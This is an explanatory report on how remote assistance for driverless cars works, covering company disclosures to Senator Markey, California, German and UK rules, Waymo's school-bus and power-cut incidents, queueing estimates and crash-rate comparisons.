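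The problem continued in 2026. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes body camera video of an empty Waymo blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. A deputy constable had to get in and drive it away. In May, a driver posted a video about two Waymos that would not move at a traffic light. According to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, she sat through ten green lights before calling the police and was stuck for 50 minutes. The video lasts 91 seconds, so the 50-minute figure rests on her own account.

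Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the agency had identified a pattern of such interference and demanded that the companies fix it. The same week, a San Francisco supervisor was calling for fines when driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Fines would give operators a stronger reason to keep their cars from stopping where they block crews. Depending on how they were designed, fines might also tempt operators to make their cars less likely to stop when uncertain.

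Better figures should become available in California. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must report "vehicle immobilizations". Each report must give the length of the stop and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on railway tracks or got stuck with others from the same fleet. A stop counts only if the car is in a traffic lane, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, then drives on by itself after a remote assistant's advice, would apparently not count.

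## How remote assistance works

When a driverless car needs help, it sends a request to an operations centre, which may be on another continent. At most companies, the person who answers cannot drive the car remotely. They might tell it which lane a row of cones closes, or suggest a way round a parked lorry. The car's software then decides whether to act on the advice.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

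Remote assistants advise a car that keeps driving itself, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes the car over a network link. California's rules for driverless cars define the two roles separately. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department matched its definitions to SAE International's standard after companies objected that its earlier wording did not fit industry practice.

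Continuous monitoring means a person watches a car's surroundings throughout the trip, whether or not they can also drive it. Waymo's and Tesla's staff wait for requests instead. Zoox told Markey that its staff monitor the fleet but get involved in a car's decisions only when it sends a request. California requires companies to monitor the condition and network connection of each driverless test car at all times, but software can do that without anyone watching the road.

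The difference between continuous monitoring and help on request matters most when a car makes a mistake without detecting it. Someone watching the cameras might have stopped a Waymo that had driven into a closed freeway lane, even if the car had not requested help.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones are arranged unusually. The car sends a query about which lane the cones are meant to close. While it waits for a reply, it keeps driving and tries to resolve the question itself.

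Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car or the seats are clean. A senior group called the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. They can also rewind the video, which helps with a question about cones because they can check what the drivers ahead did a few seconds earlier.

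The agent can answer the car's question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated scenes, draw a path for it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car faces a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the agent's guidance lets the car use a private driveway to make room. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, so the car would have needed this permission even with a better view of the street.

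The car then checks the suggestion against its own sensor data. In a video that Waymo cited to Markey, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road is clear, the car backs up to make space and rejoins the road along a path the agent proposes. According to Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, if the advice conflicts with what the car detects, the car should either request clarification or reject the advice and stay where it is. After answering, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city. If nobody can resolve the problem remotely, Waymo sends someone to collect the car.

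All seven companies that answered Markey said their cars would reject unsafe advice. This check works well against collisions, because the car can detect a cyclist in the suggested path whatever the agent says. It works less well when the agent misreads the scene, because a car that needs help to determine whether a lane is closed has little to check the reply against. If the agent wrongly says that a closed lane is open, the path will pass the check as long as the lane is empty. Such errors can happen on real roads, as when a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

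### What each company's staff can do

The table compares the companies' answers to Senator Edward J. Markey. Most of the delays come from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which adds figures the companies later gave his staff. Each delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the remote worker, and excludes the time the worker takes to respond.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
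|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; move a stopped car at 2 mph in rare cases | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car; drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | United States | 333 ms at worst |
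| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its staff drive a car directly. They may do so only after everything else has failed, once the car has stopped and its software has granted them access. The software limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla told Markey that this allows staff to move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it. This is an advantage on a railway crossing or outside a fire station, particularly for a Cybercab, which an officer cannot drive away.

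Waymo has a tool for a similar purpose, but it is far more limited than Tesla's. If a car has stopped partly on the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at a fixed angle. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, though the distinction is thin because the agent decides when the car moves. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

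The other five companies say that their staff can't drive the vehicles. Interiano presents this as a security measure too. Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an attacker who broke into the network could not drive them that way. An attacker might still send false advice, and Aurora relies on the truck to reject any that is unsafe.

Chinese companies have gone further towards remote driving. In 2020, Baidu announced a service that lets a person take over one of its cars through a 5G network in exceptional emergencies. Miller writes that Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, and its competitor WeRide both use staff who can drive the cars remotely. The staff may not do this often.

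### How 70 people can serve 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the only detailed staffing figures from a large driverless service. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of its agents are in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown to about 4,500 cars, but no newer count of agents seems to be public.

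So few people cannot watch so many cars, but they may be able to answer their questions. The average number of agents who are busy is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes:

$$N_{\text{busy}} = \lambda \times h$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour that a person has to answer, and $h$ is the average handling time in hours. If each request took 30 seconds, all 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars together drove 4 million miles a week in February, or about 24,000 miles an hour, so the agents could have answered one request for every 3 miles of driving. If each request took two minutes, they could have answered one every 11 miles.

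The true rate must be lower than these upper limits, because agents take breaks and Waymo needs spare staff for busy periods. But the calculation shows that a small remote workforce is not good evidence that the cars rarely need help. A citywide problem is also dangerous for such a system. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about 7 minutes to answer them all, and the last cars would wait for most of that time.

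### How often the cars need help

None of the seven companies would tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often its remote staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Markey's office argues that withholding the figures hides how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because its cars resolve most requests alone and sometimes ask when they could have continued safely. Waymo's objection is a good reason to publish the number of answers that changed what a car did, which Markey also requested and did not get.

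The best-known public figures come from Cruise, whose chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in November 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise also said that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that a car started a remote session every four to five miles, though the car often solved the problem before anyone helped. The time and distance figures are consistent with each other. At an average of 10 mph in city traffic, a car takes 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 3% of that is about 49 seconds, a plausible length for a session.

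Cruise's rate is a poor guide to Waymo's in 2026 because Cruise's software was different and many of its sessions were probably precautionary. Waymo also had more than twice as many cars per agent in February as Cruise had in 2023, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that its requests per mile have fallen.

According to Motional, unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions to 6%, but these percentages don't show how often its cars needed help overall. Suppose its cars made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at 10, the total over the same distance has fallen to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, other requests have risen from 10 to 94. Both explanations fit the percentages, but Motional's account of better obstacle avoidance makes the first more likely.

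### Why advice cannot prevent a collision

A remote driver reacts to video that is already slightly old, and each command takes time to get back to the car. The distance the car covers before it responds is

$$d = v \times (t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{command}})$$

where $v$ is its speed. The table uses Motional's delays of 0.3 seconds for the video and 0.08 seconds for the command, together with a reaction time of one second. (Motional's staff do not drive remotely, but its figures are the slowest typical ones that any company gave.) The last column assumes that a car waits 5 seconds for advice, since Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds".

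| Speed | Driver in the car | Remote driver | Car waiting for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4 m | 6 m | 22 m |
| 25 mph | 11 m | 15 m | 56 m |
| 65 mph | 29 m | 40 m | 145 m |

At 10 mph, a car travels less than 2 metres during the network delay, which helps explain why Tesla chose a low speed limit. At 65 mph it travels 11 metres, and another 29 if the connection freezes for a second. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a maximum delay for remote assistance.

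Advice is much slower than remote driving because a person has to understand an unfamiliar scene before answering. A car that needs to brake for a child or swerve away from a wrong-way driver cannot wait for an answer. Aurora therefore requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody responds.

A car stopped in front of a confusing row of cones can wait 5 seconds for an agent's answer, and the cones will still mean the same thing when it arrives. Advice is less reliable when the scene changes quickly. An officer directing traffic may stop a lane they were waving through a few seconds earlier, so an agent's answer can be out of date by the time the car acts on it. Motional says its staff usually help cars that are standing still or moving very slowly, which avoids most of these problems.

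Markey's office sees a serious risk in Waymo's overseas centres, partly because of their longer delays. Waymo replied that physical distance matters much less than network quality, and that its two US centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. But distance does matter across an ocean, because light in an optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A signal therefore needs at least 60 milliseconds to cover the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and the western United States, which alone would explain more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. Even so, the extra delay adds only about a fifth of a second to a round trip, which makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds.

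Markey's other objection, that these agents do not need a US driving licence, is more relevant to the quality of their advice. Waymo requires them to have a Philippine licence, a clean driving record and good English, and trains them in local US road rules. This may be enough for a question about cones, but it is a weaker safeguard when the right answer depends on a rule that differs between countries, such as when to stop for a school bus.

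Waymo retrains all its agents every six months and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. In 2025 TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including whether the agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving. Waymo says the auditor confirmed that it followed an industry code of practice. Such an audit checks procedures, and Waymo has not published how often its agents' answers are right.

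### What the law requires of remote staff

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that cover remote assistants for the first time. Under California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the text the department released for comment in January, a company may only assign a request to someone trained and certified for that type of request. The company must also explain to the department how it chooses the number of assistants on duty, though the rules set no minimum.

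California requires assistants to have one real control over the car, even though the companies describe the assistants' role as advice. They must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its lane and keep it there. This could be the most useful power an assistant has when a car is in a closed lane, provided that somebody alerts them.

Remote drivers face stricter conditions than remote assistants. The California State Assembly notes that they must have held a licence for three years, with no points for negligent driving. Those who drive heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but no such limit applies to remote drivers of taxis. Assistants need only a valid licence, and the department has confirmed that a foreign one counts.

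A later law, Senate Bill 1246, will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) records that it became law on 30 September and takes effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. If a commercial driverless car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to move it as emergency crews direct, turn it off, or put it in neutral so that the crews can push it away.

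An earlier version of the bill would have required remote assistants to work in the United States as well, with at least one remote worker for every three driverless taxis, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people, compared with the 70 Waymo had on duty. The rule would have applied only in California, but would have made driverless taxis there much more expensive to run. The final law appears to let Waymo keep using assistants in the Philippines.

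Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving system and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a way forward, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time, but must contact the passengers if it enters a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a qualification in engineering or a related technical field, far more than California requires of an assistant. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under a five-year trial that began in December 2025.

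The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle that travels with nobody responsible for driving it to have a licensed operator. This company has the main duty to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The duty to detect problems could matter when a car's software misjudges a situation with high confidence and so doesn't request help, because a company that only waits for requests may not detect the error. Detailed regulations under the Act determine how much monitoring the operator must do, and the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, recommended in 2023 that the UK ban remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country.

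## When remote assistance gives a wrong or late answer

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and on an undivided road the rule applies in both directions. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for such a bus. A remote assistant gave the wrong answer to the car's query about the bus, and the car drove past while students were boarding.

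### The answer "No"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus was standing in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind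 it followed, but there was no crash.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question to remote assistance, but the NTSB does not link the two.

Nobody has explained the agent's answer. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could refer to either. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so the agent might have missed them in a quick glance, but should not have missed the stop arms. The agent may also have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not stopping traffic. Other drivers' behaviour is often a useful clue to the rules in force, but here five drivers broke the law.

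The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither the lack of a US licence nor a slow connection seems a likely cause. The agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work overseas. Waymo's usual delay within the United States is a fraction of a second, and the stop arms were out for the whole exchange.

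### Recall 25E084 and the repeat incidents

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars over school buses because of a different fault. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It paused, drove round the front of the bus near students getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

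Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a feature that stops its cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that were stopping for a school bus wrongly predicted its next move and drove on as if they needed to clear its path. The report mentions no requests for help, and a car that made this error would probably not have sent one.

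The report also partly answers Koopman's question about whether the cars had been passing school buses all along. Waymo says this particular behaviour appeared only with the August release.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last dated 14 November. The Austin school district had listed 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district's lawyer reported by Michigan Public (2025).

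The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, Shepardson reports. The company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars had met, as well as how many they had passed.

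The January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, and another, involving a bus on a special-needs route, followed two days later. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a new one, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, though Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public.

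The fix may still have helped, because the period after it was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If the incidents also ended by mid-March, those after the fix fell within about 14 school weeks. In that case, the weekly number dropped by about a third if just over half of the incidents came after the fix, and did not drop at all if more than about 60% did.

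The absence of citations since March is good news. The evidence is strongest in Austin, where school bus cameras record passing vehicles. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car. He expected the NTSB to take one to two years to complete its final report, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028.

### When should a car overrule the agent?

Zoox told Markey that its taxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". In Austin, the lane past the bus was clear, so a check for obstacles gave the Waymo no reason to reject the agent's answer. The car's only evidence against the agent's "No" was its own reading of the lights and stop arms, and it had sent the question to the agent because that reading was uncertain.

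A car could still keep its own reading and use Bayes' rule to combine it with the agent's answer. Suppose agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time (an invented figure). A "No" is then 49 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, so the car would divide its odds that they are on by 49.

| Car's own estimate that the signals are on | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" |
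|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

If illegally passing a school bus has a penalty of 1,000 and waiting a little longer has a penalty of 5, the car should move only when the probability that passing is illegal is below 0.5%. One agent's "No" does not bring the probability that low in any row of the table. A second agent's "No" would let the car move in the first two rows, but a car whose initial estimate was 99% would still wait. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software weighs answers this way.

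The second answer helps only if the two agents are unlikely to make the same mistake. If a parked van hides the stop arms from the car's cameras, both agents may answer "No" for the same reason. Showing the second agent a different camera view and not revealing the first answer would help. But asking two people about every bus the car is unsure about doubles the work, and in an emergency remote staff may already have more requests than they can handle.

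### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

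Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests for remote assistance began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Cars waiting at dark signals do not go until an agent answers, so some of them blocked junctions.

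Waymo does not explain why requests rose five hours after the first lights failed. The sun had just set, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise, and traffic had probably also worsened.

The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, put at 63. The count of stops includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so some had nothing to do with remote assistance.

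In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most occurred between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already stuck in the road.

A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's telephone staff were evidently overloaded too, which made it harder for the city to report the cars that most urgently needed moving.

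SFMTA is careful about these figures. Power cuts disrupt traffic with or without driverless cars, and busy staff recorded only some of the incidents.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, because the cars stopped and asked for help as Waymo had designed them to. But Waymo's design choices also determined how often the cars asked, and therefore how many staff it needed.

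### How a queue forms

A calculation with invented rates shows how quickly remote staff can become overloaded. Seventy agents who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour, 50 requests arrive per minute and most agents are free. Then the power fails in one city, and 800 of the cars start requesting help every three minutes. Those cars send 267 requests a minute and the other 2,200 send 37, for a total of about 300. The backlog grows by about 160 requests in the first minute.

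It does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask again. The queue levels off when requests arrive only as fast as the agents can answer them:

$$\frac{800}{3 + W} + \frac{2{,}200}{60 + W} = 140$$

Here $W$ is the time between a request and its answer. Each affected car drives for three minutes and then waits $W$ minutes for an answer. The equation gives a wait of about 4.5 minutes, so around 480 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment. Cars elsewhere that ask for help wait just as long, even in cities with no power cut, unless the company reserves some agents for them.

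| Change | Time to get an answer | Affected cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 minutes | 480 |
| Affected cars ask every six minutes | 1.7 minutes | 170 |
| 140 agents instead of 70 | 30 seconds | 115 |
| Affected cars ask once an hour, as usual | 30 seconds | 7 |

Doubling the staff cuts the wait by nearly 90% because the agents can then keep up, but the company would have to pay 70 extra people to be ready for a few bad hours a year. The example is far worse than the real power cut. At these rates, the affected cars would have made 1,593 long stops in about 15 minutes.

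The order in which agents take requests also affects how long cars wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. Some of the stuck Waymos in San Francisco were blocking each other. An agent who answers the car at the back of such a group can't free it until someone has moved the one in front.

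Waymo has since adopted a measure close to the one in the last row of the table. It can mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark signals, a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An automatic alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service, so an early alert could make a large difference.

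Sending fewer questions to remote staff keeps traffic moving, but it also removes a human check, so the car's own judgement has to be better. Police were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions that evening, and a car that no longer asks has to recognise an officer by itself. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its fleet because the cars did not always obey people directing traffic, though nothing published links that fault to the new instructions for power cuts.

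### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Early on a Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a video in which bystanders plead with the car to move.

About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. The officer got in after another 30 seconds, then needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance had found another route by then, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

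The officer and Waymo's staff followed the intended procedure, and it worked, but it was slow for an ambulance and took an officer away from a shooting. Waymo's agents could not drive the car out of the way themselves. They could have suggested a path if the car had requested help, but the people moving all around it might soon have blocked that path. It is not publicly known whether the car made such a request.

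### Joining a scene in the middle

A remote assistant starts with less information than a driver who has watched the situation develop. The assistant has to build up what researchers call "situation awareness", which they usually divide into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. The question sent by the Waymo in Austin covered only the first level. A question such as "What is this bus doing?" would have given the assistant more reason to think about children and look for the stop arms, though it would also have taken longer to answer.

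Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers of automated cars needed about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic when they had to take over. Someone joining through a video link may need longer, because a flat image makes distances harder to judge and the person doesn't know what happened in the previous minute.

In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten participants eight driving videos to find out what people notice in an unfamiliar scene. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. Unlike Waymo's prompt, this method avoids directing their attention with a specific question. With so few participants, the study is better for finding out what people look for than for measuring how often they miss something.

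*Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) reports experiments in which people understood a scene less well when they had a rear-view feed in addition to the front camera. Participants who watched all-round video in a headset made faster and more accurate decisions than those who watched it on a screen.

Remote staff usually get the driver's view, in which objects in front can hide others behind them. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) compared this view with one from above and behind the car and one from directly overhead. The 37 participants assisted a simulated car at a busy junction, in clear weather and in fog. The view affected how long they took to decide, but the best view depended on the situation.

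The team also used the car's sensor data to draw boxes round other road users, which helped make up for the fog. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, such boxes reduced collisions when participants had to approve a difficult left turn. But the boxes come from the car's own software, so a cyclist it fails to detect will have no box, and an agent who has learned to rely on boxes may overlook the cyclist too.

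Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) report a more reassuring result in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*. They recruited 34 people with the technical qualifications that German law requires of a remote supervisor and gave them three kinds of simulated request. In one, a car had stopped for a puddle because it could not interpret the reflections of nearby buildings. The others involved a blocked lane and a change of route.

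In some runs, participants also had to compare each new item with one they had seen one or two steps earlier. This memory task simulated other work, such as handling a second car's request. Participants still resolved the requests quickly and reported a good enough understanding of the scene.

But the participants rated their own understanding, and someone who confidently gives a wrong answer about a school bus might also report understanding the scene well. The requests were also typical, and the participants, all aged 31 or younger, were not several hours into a shift.

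Fatigue and boredom are harder to study in a short experiment. Remote assistants may have little to do for long periods and then face many requests at once. Schrank and colleagues cite the 2016 train collision at Bad Aibling in Germany, which killed twelve people after a controller was distracted by a game on his phone. A remote assistant usually has more protection against mistakes than that controller had, because the car keeps checking for obstacles, but those checks did not stop the Waymo from passing the stop arm.

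### Training, planning and staying away

Practice helps people who drive remotely. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) found that the first 200 kilometres were especially important. New remote drivers often braked too hard, and the safety drivers in the vehicles had to intervene much less as the remote drivers gained experience. Remote assistants do a different job, but they might also benefit from practising on rare scenes, such as a school bus seen from the front.

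Bogg and Birrell, at Coventry University, tested a display that shows how long a car has been standing still and alerts the operator after 10 seconds. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. It was designed for people who monitor several cars at once, so it would be less useful to a company whose staff wait for requests.

For school buses, the surest remedy is to keep the cars away from them, as the Austin district asked. The company would lose some rides, but this remedy does not depend on the car or the agent reading the signals correctly. Koopman suggests other options, including putting safety drivers in the cars, using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses, and suspending a fleet for repeated violations under a points system.

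SFMTA wants the state to require plans for large emergencies that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, called for regulation of remote assistance itself. Smith adds that plans should allow for a complete loss of communications, when no number of remote agents would help.

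San Francisco has reason to want binding rules. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response, and the company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Dispatchers were on hold again during a disruption in December 2025. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the December disruption and described better training for hotline staff and a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff.

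Waymo does not appear to have published a test of these changes under heavy load. It could run one by sending its agents thousands of simulated requests and measuring how long the answers take and how many are wrong.

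## What crash statistics show and leave out

The failures described in earlier sections occurred during a great deal of uneventful driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance.

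### Waymo compared with human drivers

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA. Waymo takes its own crashes from those reports and compares them with a human benchmark, which is an estimate of how many crashes local drivers would have had over the same number of miles. The benchmark is based on police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

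The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The confidence intervals exclude uncertainty in the benchmark, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
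| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

In a letter of February 2026, Waymo claimed a 90% reduction in the most serious crashes over 127 million miles. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported a figure of 92% from a later release, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives 94% over 220 million miles. These percentages suggest that the number of such crashes stayed at about three while the mileage rose by about 73%. That is a good sign, but Waymo counts a crash in this category only once it has the police report, so recent ones may be missing.

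Waymo's newest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Across 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

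Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Driverless car companies report scrapes that a private driver would never mention to the police, so the team read the reports of 977 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

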